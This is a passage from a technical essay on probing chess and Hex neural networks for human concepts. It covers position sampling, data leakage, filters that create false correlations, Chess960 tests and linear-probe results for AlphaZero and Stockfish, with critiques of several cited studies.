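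McGrath and colleagues also split their data by position, but their leakage was probably milder because they took so few positions from each game. If their 100,000 games had 80 positions each, or 8 million in total, a training set of 100,000 positions would include one in 80. A test position would then have a 63% chance of sharing its game with at least one training position, but only a 2.5% chance of having an immediate neighbour in the training set.

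The risk was greater for their rare yes-or-no concepts. They balanced positive and negative examples, and some concepts had so few positives that the training set shrank to as few as 50,363 positions. For these concepts, they may have used nearly every positive example available, including runs of positions from the same game. A random split would put parts of such a run in both the training and test sets. Retraining these probes with whole games held out would show how much of the accuracy remains.

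Similar positions also add less information than their number suggests. Suppose a researcher takes m positions from each of n games, and the quantity of interest has the same correlation ρ between any two positions in a game. The average over one game has the variance

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

where σ² is the variance for a single position. With independent positions, the variance would be σ²/m. The whole sample is therefore worth

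N = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent positions. For 1,000 games of 80 positions with ρ = 0.2, this gives 80,000 / (1 + 79 × 0.2), or about 4,800. The table shows what happens if the researcher takes fewer positions per game or uses more games.

| Games | Positions per game | Total positions | Equivalent independent positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | 4,762 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 4,412 |
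| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 33,333 |

With ρ = 0.2, no game can provide more information than five independent positions, however long it lasts. Spreading the same 80,000 positions over ten times as many games makes the sample about seven times as informative. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero's training also limited the positions taken from each game, to at most 30 on average, because successive positions are strongly correlated and using all of them could increase overfitting.

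The value of ρ depends on the concept. A pawn structure might have ρ = 0.8, which would reduce the 80,000 positions to about 1,250. A fork usually lasts only a move or two, so its ρ could be close to zero. The formula is a simplification, since neighbouring positions resemble each other more than distant ones do. It also applies more directly to averages, such as a probe's test accuracy, than to the fitting of thousands of weights, but it is still a useful guide to error bars. If a probe's mistakes have ρ = 0.2 within games of 80 positions, the standard error of its accuracy is about four times the value calculated from independent positions. Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole games and measuring how much the accuracy varies.

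### One concept, two archives

Even a large, properly divided sample may give a result that holds only for its archive. The clearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene-recognition network using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They labelled 123 of its neurons by the objects that activated them most. For 60 of these neurons, the two collections gave very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

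Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept vectors for 32 objects with each collection. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the vectors separated images with and without the object reasonably well, with a mean score above 85% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible for the low similarity. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend using data similar to the network's training data.

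That advice favours Leela's training games over Lichess games for a study of Leela. But all chess positions use the same board and pieces, so two chess archives may differ less than two collections of photographs. The image result is a reason to test chess concepts on more than one archive, but it is not evidence that they will fail.

A chess version of the experiment could use BT4 and the concept "my king is exposed". The researcher would draw equal numbers of games from Leela's training data and from Lichess, take eight positions per game, and hold out some games from each archive for testing. They would then fit the same kind of probe to the same layer for each archive, producing a vector v_L for Leela's games and v_H for human games. Two samples from a single archive can also produce different vectors, so the researcher should fit vectors to two separate halves of each archive and use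 the similarity between those vectors as a baseline for comparing v_L and v_H.

Comparing the scores v_L · z and v_H · z on the same held-out positions would also help. If many activations rise and fall together, two vectors can point in different directions and still rank positions in almost the same order. The choice of archive would then change the reported direction but hardly affect which positions count as examples of the concept.

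A more worrying result would be a vector that works on the archive it was fitted on but fails on the other. In amateur games, exposed kings may often occur in lost positions, whereas a strong engine may expose its king only when it gets something in return. The vector v_H could then partly represent losing, and would give low scores to exposed kings in Leela's games. To test this, the researcher could select positions so that both archives have the same share of exposed kings and the same spread of material and evaluations, then refit the vectors. If each vector now works on both archives, the original difference came from the mix of positions. If the failure remains, the archives probably differ in some way the researcher has not matched, or the label covers several patterns that the network represents separately.

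## Choosing opening positions and filtering moves

After choosing an archive, a researcher has to decide how the games begin and which positions to keep. These decisions determine which concepts appear in the sample and which appear together.

### Openings and pawn structures

Engines tend to repeat a few lines unless their openings are varied. Self-play training avoids this with random early moves. In other games, an engine may take its first moves from an opening book, a stored collection of openings, instead of calculating them. The organisers of tournaments such as TCEC choose the opening, often one that favours White, because strong engines usually draw from a level position. The engines then swap colours and replay the opening so that each plays the better side once.

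The opening matters for the study of concepts because, as Schut and colleagues explain, it determines the pawn structure, and with it the best squares for the pieces, the weak squares and the plans that make sense. In one line of the French Defence, for example, White's pawns on d4 and e5 and Black's on d5 and e6 block the centre, and Black's light-squared bishop becomes a "bad bishop", shut in by its own pawns. In the Scandinavian Defence, White's e-pawn captures Black's d-pawn on move 2 and Black's queen recaptures, which opens lines for both sides. A sample of French games would have plenty of bad bishops but few open files. A probe trained on it could also learn to detect a black pawn on e6 instead of a bad bishop, since the two would usually occur together.

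If the unbalanced openings imposed on the engines often give White extra space, a vector for "White has more space" can partly represent "White is winning". Swapping the engines' colours makes the match fair but does not separate the two concepts, because White has the extra space in both games.

Schut and colleagues fitted vectors to 12 well-known openings, using the lines AlphaZero chose and the lines it rejected. The vectors ranked 99–100% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 92% for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. Part of the difference may be due to the similarity of positions from the same opening. Holding out whole openings for testing, and not just whole games, would avoid this. If a vector for "bad bishop" works in openings absent from its training data, it probably does not depend on one pawn structure.

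### Playing strength in Chess960

Chess960 places White's back-row pieces at random, with the king between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours, and Black's pieces mirror White's. This gives 960 possible starting positions, including the normal one. General principles should still work in this game, but memorised openings should not.

Networks seem to play Chess960 worse than standard chess, although the size of the difference depends on the test. Ruoss and colleagues tested a small, 9-million-parameter version of their searchless transformer. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2054 in standard chess, but 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

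For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained their own network with 270 million parameters. On Lichess, where it played humans and programs, its rating was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. But in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. The researchers suspect that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and so play worse in Chess960 too, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. The two Lichess ratings also come from different groups of players, and the network was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess but only 42.9% in Chess960. The tournament results are therefore better evidence of how well the network copes with Chess960. The tournament's Chess960 games began after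 Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so the network's difficulties went beyond the unfamiliar starting position.

### Human concepts in Chess960

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025, Creative AI track), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used Chess960 to test concepts instead of playing strength. They studied the large, 18-layer version of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. They took standard positions from the 1,500 in the Strategic Test Suite, concentrating on six of its themes. They also collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each theme, and had experts rated above 2200 label them.

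They trained three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. One was a sparse concept vector, and another was logistic regression, which also uses a weighted sum but turns it into a probability. Both read the activation of a single token. The third was a small neural network that read all 79 tokens. Lomasov and colleagues ran each probe in four scenarios:

- **Scenario I:** train and test on standard positions.
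- **Scenario II:** train on standard positions and test on Chess960.
- **Scenario III:** train and test on a mixture.
- **Scenario IV:** train and test on Chess960.

The table gives the concept vector's accuracy in the first two scenarios, and the drop from I to II for all three probes.

| Concept | Vector, I (%) | Vector, II (%) | Drop, vector (points) | Drop, logistic regression (points) | Drop, neural probe (points) |
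|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

In Lomasov and colleagues' figures, the drops in accuracy range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, and only four of the 18 reach 10 points. These figures do not support their description of a 10–20% drop. Even as a share of the original accuracy, the largest drop is 15%.

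Accuracy fell for every concept and every probe, so there is probably a real difference between the two sets of positions, but a drop of four or five percentage points for one concept could easily be chance. Lomasov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the positions without a concept, but if each Chess960 test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of almost five points.

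### Memorisation and other explanations

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding of the concepts. If memory is responsible for the drop, it is more likely to be memory of familiar pawn structures and piece placements than of opening moves, because the Strategic Test Suite consists of middlegames and endgames, where memorised opening moves have usually run out. Some connection between openings and concepts is still plausible, since McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's opening knowledge developed rapidly at around the same time as many human concepts became predictable from its activations.

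The network may also process unusual positions less reliably, regardless of what it has memorised. In experiments by Mészáros and colleagues, 96.5% of the network's moves were legal in Chess960 starting positions, compared with 99.4% in the tournament games, which began ten moves later. Unfamiliar input therefore seems to matter most at the start of the game, so it is a weaker explanation for a drop measured later, although it could have subtler effects than illegal moves.

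A third possibility is that accuracy fell because the two sets of positions were chosen differently. In the Strategic Test Suite, a position belongs to a theme because the right move applies that theme. The Chess960 positions come from a different source, and other people chose them as clear examples of each concept. The experiments with image collections showed that vectors for the same concept can differ between two sets of examples. To separate the effects, the experts who chose the Chess960 positions could select and label 240 positions from standard games in the same way. If accuracy on these also fell by about eight points, the randomised starting positions would not be the cause.

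The mixed training in Scenario III provides some evidence against memorisation. The concept vector's accuracy for centre control rose from 77.2% to 82.8%, and its accuracy for four of the other five concepts, all but central pawn play, stayed within 1.5 points of Scenario I. If the network represented these concepts in completely different ways in the two games, a single vector should have been less accurate across both. However, Lomasov and colleagues do not report separate results for the two games, and about 71% of the mixture was standard chess if it contained all the positions for the six themes.

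The Scenario IV results are harder to interpret. Logistic regression was less accurate for all six concepts when trained on Chess960 positions than on standard ones, and Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are inherently harder for the network to interpret. But five-fold cross-validation left only 32 of the 40 examples of each concept for training. The neural probe, by contrast, was more accurate in Scenario IV than in Scenario II for every concept. Repeating Scenario I with only 40 standard positions per concept would show how much the small sample matters.

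### Do human concepts fade in deeper layers?

Lomasov and colleagues also report that the probes were less accurate in deeper layers, falling from about 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to typically 50–65% in layer 15. They conclude that early layers represent chess much as people do, while deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

Much of this decline may have a simpler explanation. Lomasov and colleagues added the network's chosen move to the input, and the two linear probes read the token that the network uses to score this move. In the test suite, the right move often reveals the theme. If the move advances the b-pawn, the theme is likely to be the advance of the a-, b- or c-pawns, and a knight move suggests an outpost. A probe on an early layer could therefore identify the theme by recognising the move, while a later layer might keep only the information the network needs to score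 it.

The results on standard positions fit this explanation. All three probes were least accurate for centre control and for open files and diagonals, which are probably the hardest themes to guess from the move alone. The shortcut might also work less well on the Chess960 positions, if the experts chose them for what was on the board and not for the next move. Training the same probes on only the chosen move would show how much of their accuracy comes from that move.

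The neural probe could use information from every token, and it also became less accurate with depth. But its accuracy on standard positions was only 57–67% to begin with, so it is too weak to show that the information had disappeared. In AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues could still find vectors for the test suite's themes in the last layer before the policy and value heads split. These vectors may partly represent who is winning, because the method compared AlphaZero's preferred lines with clearly worse ones. Still, the evidence that human concepts fade in deeper layers is weak, and a concept used in layer 5 can affect the move even if it isn't readable in layer 15.

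### Common position filters

Skipping the opening moves, as Poupart did, prevents a few well-known positions from dominating the sample. A fixed cut-off, such as his at ply 20, doesn't account for how long players follow known theory, which may be 20 moves in a popular opening and only five in a rare one. Researchers can instead drop any position that occurs in more than, say, ten games in the archive. Either method removes many positions in which castling is still possible, which makes the sample less suitable for studying development or early king safety.

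Removing duplicate positions has a similar purpose. For Leela, this should also cover pairs of positions that become identical when the colours are swapped, since their inputs are almost the same. To measure how often a concept matters in actual play, it is better to keep one copy of each position and weight it by the number of times it occurred.

Some filters drop positions in which the side to move is in check or the best move is a capture, because labels can be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White appears to be a queen ahead for one ply. But this filter also removes most of the positions where a threat is real. In the four-piece example from earlier, Black's knight on c6 attacks White's queen on d4. With Black to move, the best move is to capture the queen, so the filter drops the position. In many of the remaining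 positions with an attacked queen, capturing it will not be the best move, for example because the attacking piece is pinned and cannot capture. A vector for "I am attacking the queen" would then mainly represent attacks that do not work.

The sample also depends on whether the filter checks the move played in the game or the move an engine would choose. If a player overlooks a capture, a filter based on the game move keeps the position, while one based on the engine's choice removes it. Dropping single positions is especially harmful for dynamic concepts because it leaves gaps in the sequence of moves.

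Balancing the sample by game phase means taking, for example, equal numbers of opening, middlegame and endgame positions. This stops a probe for "active king" from merely detecting endgames, where kings are usually more active. Researchers can also balance by evaluation, so that positions with and without a concept are equally good for the side to move. But a player with an exposed king can have a level position only if something makes up for it, such as an extra piece. In a sample of level positions, exposed kings will therefore tend to occur with extra material, and the vector for an exposed king may partly represent that material.

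Other filters keep only forced lines, in which one move is much better than the rest. This makes it easier to say what the network should have calculated, which is why Jenner and colleagues used such positions to search for signs of look-ahead. The filter also affects how well a network seems to play. Mészáros and colleagues' transformer chose Stockfish's top move in 70.5% of puzzles but only 56.3% of ordinary positions.

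The choice of test positions can reverse an experiment's conclusion. Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data all positions that are possible only after a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the network on such positions. It agreed with Stockfish on 67.7% of the puzzles but only 30.5% of the ordinary positions with extra pieces. The network would therefore seem to handle unfamiliar positions well if tested only on puzzles, and badly if tested only on ordinary positions. The lower figure may understate its ability, because a player with three queens usually has many winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's is not necessarily a mistake.

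### Positions on which two versions disagree

Schut and colleagues wanted positions in which AlphaZero used knowledge it had gained late in training. They took the final network and a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, from step 512,000. The checkpoint was 75 Elo points weaker. They went through their 1,308 AlphaZero games and kept a position x only if

argmax π_final(x) ≠ argmax π_earlier(x)

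where argmax π(x) is the move to which that version's policy head gives the highest probability. This left 3,974 positions, about three per game, and they used only these to search for new concepts.

The filter needs no human labels, and it selects positions in which the last part of training changed the preferred move. But a change of preference is not always an improvement. Schut and colleagues state that a player rated 75 points higher can expect to score 0.68 points per game, whereas the Elo formula gives

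1 / (1 + 10^(−75/400)) ≈ 0.61

so the two versions are closer in strength than they suggest, and in some of the kept positions the earlier version may have preferred the better move.

In other positions, the moves may be equally good. Suppose the final network gives one move a probability of 31% and another 30%, and the checkpoint gives the same two moves 30% and 31%. The position passes the filter even though almost nothing has changed. One could estimate how often this happens by comparing the final network with another of the same strength, since their disagreements would not reflect overall improvement. Another check would be to run a long search on each position and keep it only if the final network's move is better.

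People may have known a concept for centuries even if AlphaZero learned it late. In the journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the filter does not ensure that concepts are new to humans, and they test for novelty separately. The filter can also miss concepts that no human knows, and this error is harder to correct. If AlphaZero learned such a concept early in training, both versions will probably play the same move, and the filter will drop the position.

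When choosing puzzles for grandmasters, Schut and colleagues applied the disagreement filter again and added three requirements. AlphaZero's value estimate had to match the results of self-play from the position, the predicted result had to stay the same along the lines they showed, and the solution could not be a known endgame result. They did not require the best move to be much better than the alternatives, because AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy and the rule would have favoured tactical positions over strategic ones.

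One puzzle that passed the filter shows a drawback of this decision. AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 in an endgame it evaluated as a draw, while the grandmaster wanted to move the rook or the king to e1. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzle was uninformative because many other moves were viable.

### How a filter can create a false link

A filter can make two unrelated traits appear connected. Suppose half of all positions have an exposed king, half have an undefended piece, and the two traits are independent. A researcher keeps only the positions on which two versions of a network disagree. The versions disagree on 40% of positions with at least one of the traits and 10% of those with neither. Out of 1,000 positions, the filter keeps 325.

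| Traits | Positions before the filter | Probability of being kept | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed king and undefended piece | 250 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Exposed king only | 250 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Undefended piece only | 250 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Neither | 250 | 0.1 | 25 |

Before filtering, exposed kings were equally common in positions with and without an undefended piece. Among the positions that passed the filter, the king was exposed in 100 of the 200 with an undefended piece (50%), but in 100 of the 125 without one (80%). The difference arose because a position without an undefended piece was much more likely to pass the filter if its king was exposed.

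A probe can exploit this link by ignoring the king and predicting "exposed" whenever no piece is undefended. It would correctly classify 50% of the kept positions with an exposed king and 80% of those without, giving 65% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each. On unfiltered positions, it would do no better than chance. A held-out test set that has gone through the same filter does not reveal the problem.

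To see which filters have this effect, let k₁₁ be the probability of keeping a position with both traits, k₁₀ and k₀₁ the probabilities for positions with only one, and k₀₀ the probability for positions with neither. If the traits were independent before the filter, their odds ratio afterwards is

k₁₁k₀₀ / (k₁₀k₀₁)

An odds ratio of 1 means the traits are unrelated. In the example, the ratio is (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.25, so the traits now occur together less often than they would by chance. A filter that depends on only one of the two traits leaves the ratio at 1.

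A researcher who knows how often the filter keeps each kind of position can undo its effect by weighting the kept positions. Each one counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times if it has at least one trait, and 1/0.1 = 10 times if it has neither. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 positions again. This works only for traits the researcher has thought of, and it fails if the filter removes a group completely. A simpler safeguard is to train on filtered positions but also test on unfiltered ones.

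### What to publish about the selection

A study should list its openings, with the number of games from each, and include any opening book it used. It should give its filters in the order applied, with exact thresholds, engine versions and search settings, and the number of positions left after each step. Schut and colleagues report that their disagreement filter left 3,974 positions, but in one place they describe sampling 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and in another going through each game. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the versions disagreed. The share was about 13% if the filter started from the sample of 30,000, and probably much lower if it started from all positions in the games.

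Researchers should also publish the positions they keep, each with its game, move number and history. Poupart released his games, boards and sampled lines, and warned that his sampling choices might have biased the results. Others can use that material to try different choices.

A random sample of the rejected positions is just as useful, because nobody can measure a filter's effect from the kept positions alone. For both groups, the study should report how often the concept occurs, both overall and together with basic traits such as game phase, material balance, evaluation and side to move. In the example above, this comparison would have revealed the false link before anyone trained a probe.

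## Testing for known concepts with linear probes

A researcher can use a sample of positions to test whether a network's activations contain a concept people already know. The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of one layer's activations.

### Fitting the probe

To test for a concept such as "I can capture the opponent's queen", a researcher labels each position 1 if the concept is true and 0 otherwise. The researcher then fits a separate probe for each layer on the training games, tunes it on the validation games and scores it on the test games.

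For a concept with a numerical scale, such as mobility, the probe's prediction is w · z + b, where z is the layer's activation, w contains one weight for each of its numbers and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues chose w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where N is the number of training positions and cₙ is the label of position n. The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, and multiplies the total by λ. This is the penalty that keeps most weights at zero, and it makes it harder for a probe with 16,384 weights to fit accidents of the training positions.

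For a yes-or-no concept, the formula becomes

(1/N) Σ (σ(w · zₙ + b) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the weighted sum into a probability. This is a form of logistic regression, although the standard version replaces the squared error with a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability. McGrath and colleagues tried λ values of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for numerical concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts.

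The penalty can make a probe miss information that a layer clearly represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a layer that marks the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured. Suppose the layer has a 1 at that square and 0 everywhere else. In a sample where half the positions have the concept, the formula gives a square a non-zero weight only if the queen is capturable there in more than about 4λ of all positions. With λ = 0.01, that is 4%. But the positive half is spread over 64 squares, an average of 0.8% each, so the probe would use only a few common squares. Stronger activations lower the threshold, but a concept that can appear anywhere on the board is still harder for the probe to detect.

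### Scoring the probe

For numerical concepts, the usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ (cₘ − ĉₘ)² / Σ (cₘ − c̄)²

where ĉₘ is the prediction for test position m and c̄ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. An r² of 0.75 sounds high, but it means that the typical error is still half as large as it would be if the probe always guessed the average.

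Accuracy on yes-or-no concepts can be even more misleading. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 positions. Always guessing "absent" gives 90% accuracy, so a probe with 95% accuracy only halves the number of errors, from 100 to 50. If all 50 errors are missed examples, the probe finds just half the positions with the concept, but if they are all false alarms, it finds every one.

McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. They rescaled the accuracy to

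s = 2 × accuracy − 1

so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. They write that this allows a direct comparison with r², but the two scales differ. On a balanced sample, a probe that classifies 90% of positions correctly has s = 0.8, while its yes-or-no predictions have an r² of only 0.6.

A balanced test also doesn't show how a probe would perform in ordinary games, which matters to anyone who wants to use it to collect examples. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of positions with the concept and 95% of those without it. If the concept occurs in 10% of positions, about a third of the positions the probe flags will be false alarms. If it occurs in 1%, about five in six will be.

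### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, such as king safety, mobility and the total score. They chose this version because earlier analyses had compared AlphaZero's play with it. They also wrote programs for 116 more specific concepts, including forks, pins and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). Using positions from 100,000 human games, they fitted probes to the input and all 20 layers of AlphaZero networks saved at different points during a million training steps. This gave a grid of scores for each concept, showing when in training and where in the network a probe could detect the concept.

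For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, these scores increased with depth over the early layers and typically levelled off by layer 10. A second training run gave similar results. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute things outside their list of concepts. The table shows some of the variation.

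| Concept | What the label measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's evaluation of the position | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| Queen capture | Whether a side can take the enemy queen | Rises over the early layers to a high score |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give mate if it were their turn | Rises through the whole network |
| Threats | Stockfish's score for undefended pieces, pawn attacks and similar features | Peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
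| Imbalance | Stockfish's score for combinations of pieces, such as the bishop pair | Peaks early and is unreadable in the last layer |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

The result for mate threats suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search, because the label depends on a move the opponent has not made. The concepts with low scores were disproportionately about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is partly responsible, since a position usually has more pawns than other pieces, which would spread the information over more activations.

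A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can treat the queen as safe because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to anticipate the capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined, so they had not searched for a striking example.

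They then reversed the procedure and used concepts to predict the value head's output:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only the differences in piece counts, the weights after 128,000 training steps were close to the piece values taught to beginners. When c contained six Stockfish concepts, the weights for king safety, threats and mobility became substantial only from about 32,000 steps. The timing of "space" is less certain. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues describe it as emerging late, but in the journal version, which covers three training runs, space and material are the first two concepts to matter.

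### Patterns found without labels

A list of human concepts cannot reveal anything that is not on it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also broke activations into parts without using labels, through non-negative matrix factorisation. They arranged the activations for 10,000 positions in a table Z with one row per square and 256 columns, then looked for tables Ω and F without negative entries such that

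Z ≈ ΩF

Each of the 36 rows of F is a pattern of activations, called a factor. Ω gives the amount of each factor on each square, so one can draw these amounts on the board.

One factor represented diagonal moves. It covered only short moves in the first layer, and longer ones appeared in later layers. A factor in layer 3 seemed to represent how many enemy pieces could move to a square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the side to play. But McGrath and colleagues based these descriptions on examples and did not test them by changing the input. Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained.

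### AlphaZero's openings and human history

If chess knowledge has a natural order, a network that learns by itself might repeat the history of human play. McGrath and colleagues compared the first moves favoured by AlphaZero's policy head with those in recorded games since the fifteenth century. They measured the variety of first moves by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of move i. An even choice among 2ᴴ moves has an entropy of H bits.

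| Player | Period | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero | After a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Humans | 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Humans, top level | End of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero initially played every opening move and gradually came to favor fewer, while human play became more varied after starting almost entirely with 1.e4. The comparison is uneven because the earliest human period contains only 135 recorded games, mostly by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. The randomness in AlphaZero's training games also gives every move some chance of being played.

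Most of AlphaZero's basic opening knowledge appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. After 1.e4, for example, the combined probability of four standard replies rose from 20% to 80%. Material had become important slightly earlier, so learning what pieces are worth may have helped the network recognise good openings. The exact timing depends on training settings, such as how often a newer network takes over the self-play games.

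Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps misjudged material, and that AlphaZero mainly improved in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000 steps. This agrees with the order in which the concepts gained weight in predicting the value head. He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the team played matches from ten tactical and ten quiet openings. The version from 64,000 steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the one from 32,000 in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. This 22-point difference is weak evidence for his suspicion because each group had only ten openings.

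Some move preferences differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White develops a bishop to b5 on move 3, two of four AlphaZero networks gave the reply 3...a6 a probability of over 85%. The other two gave almost as much or more to 3...Nf6. Human experts consider the moves about equally good. McGrath and colleagues found similar concept scores in the two runs they probed, so networks with much the same readable concepts may still choose different moves.

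### Stockfish's network

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* also compared Stockfish 14.1's network with the handwritten evaluation that the engine still contained, on positions from a dataset generated by Leela. The researchers tried to predict each evaluation from a weighted sum of the handwritten concepts. They measured each concept's importance by its Shapley value, which is the average increase in r² from adding that concept, over every order in which the concepts could be added.

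| Concept | Share of r², neural network | Share of r², handwritten evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

The study reports that the concepts explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's evaluation. But Shapley values should add up to the total r², and the values for all 13 concepts add up to about 0.75. For the handwritten evaluation, they add up to 1, as they should. The study does not explain the discrepancy. Even if the higher figure is correct, the concepts leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

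King safety shows the largest change. It contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the handwritten one, yet the network still seems to account for it. In positions where the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides, the handwritten one often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack by a rook or queen, while the network's was more realistic. The network's evaluation also accounted for forks and pawns about to promote. These findings come from manual inspection of selected positions, but they suggest that the network evaluates king safety in a way the handwritten formula does not capture. They also show that a network can detect such threats without a policy head, since Stockfish's network has none.

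### Networks that imitate people

Researchers can also use probes to compare networks that imitate players of different strengths, such as the Maia networks. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* reports that many human concepts are easier to decode from networks that imitate stronger players. Simple concepts are easiest to decode early in the network and complex ones later, much as in AlphaZero.

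One explanation is that strong players rely more on these concepts, so a network needs them to predict strong players' moves. But such networks are also trained on different games, and stronger players reach different positions, so a network might represent an outpost more clearly because its training games contained more outposts. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the networks on the same positions, labelled with the moves that players of different strengths would choose. Even then, a probe on the network would provide a hypothesis about human thinking, which they would need to test on people.

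### Concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al.) probed an AlphaZero-style network for patterns that Hex players teach beginners. In a "bridge", for example, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other to connect the pieces.

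The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept instead of collecting games. Boards without the concept had the same number of pieces, but the pieces that would have formed the pattern were placed randomly. A probe therefore could not succeed by counting pieces. However, such boards may never occur in play.

They trained a second set of probes on scrambled boards, with the cells rearranged in the same way on every board. This preserved all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. Selectivity is the accuracy on the original boards minus the accuracy on the scrambled ones. It was high for bridges that could win the game at once, but low for some patterns along the edge. These edge patterns have fewer possible arrangements, so they were probably easy to detect even on scrambled boards.

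Patterns that could decide the game immediately were most readable in the final layers, and those with only long-term value were most readable in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar trend in AlphaZero's chess concepts, where check is most readable in later layers than imbalance. They suggest that immediate concepts either need information from the whole board or feed directly into the choice of move.

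The researchers also set up positions in which the network had to use a pattern to win. Performance on these tests began to improve before the probe scores did, and the search succeeded earlier than the policy head alone. This suggests that the search discovered the patterns first and training then transferred them to the network. The trained network was still weak on some useful human concepts. It played a pointless move in 25% of the tests for "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result. It may have had little reason to avoid such moves when they did not change who won.

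### Is the probe learning the concept by itself?

Because a probe is trained on labels, it may learn to compute a concept that the network itself never computed. McGrath and colleagues reduced this risk by using a linear probe with a penalty on its weights. They also found that, for most concepts, probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network did not score highly.

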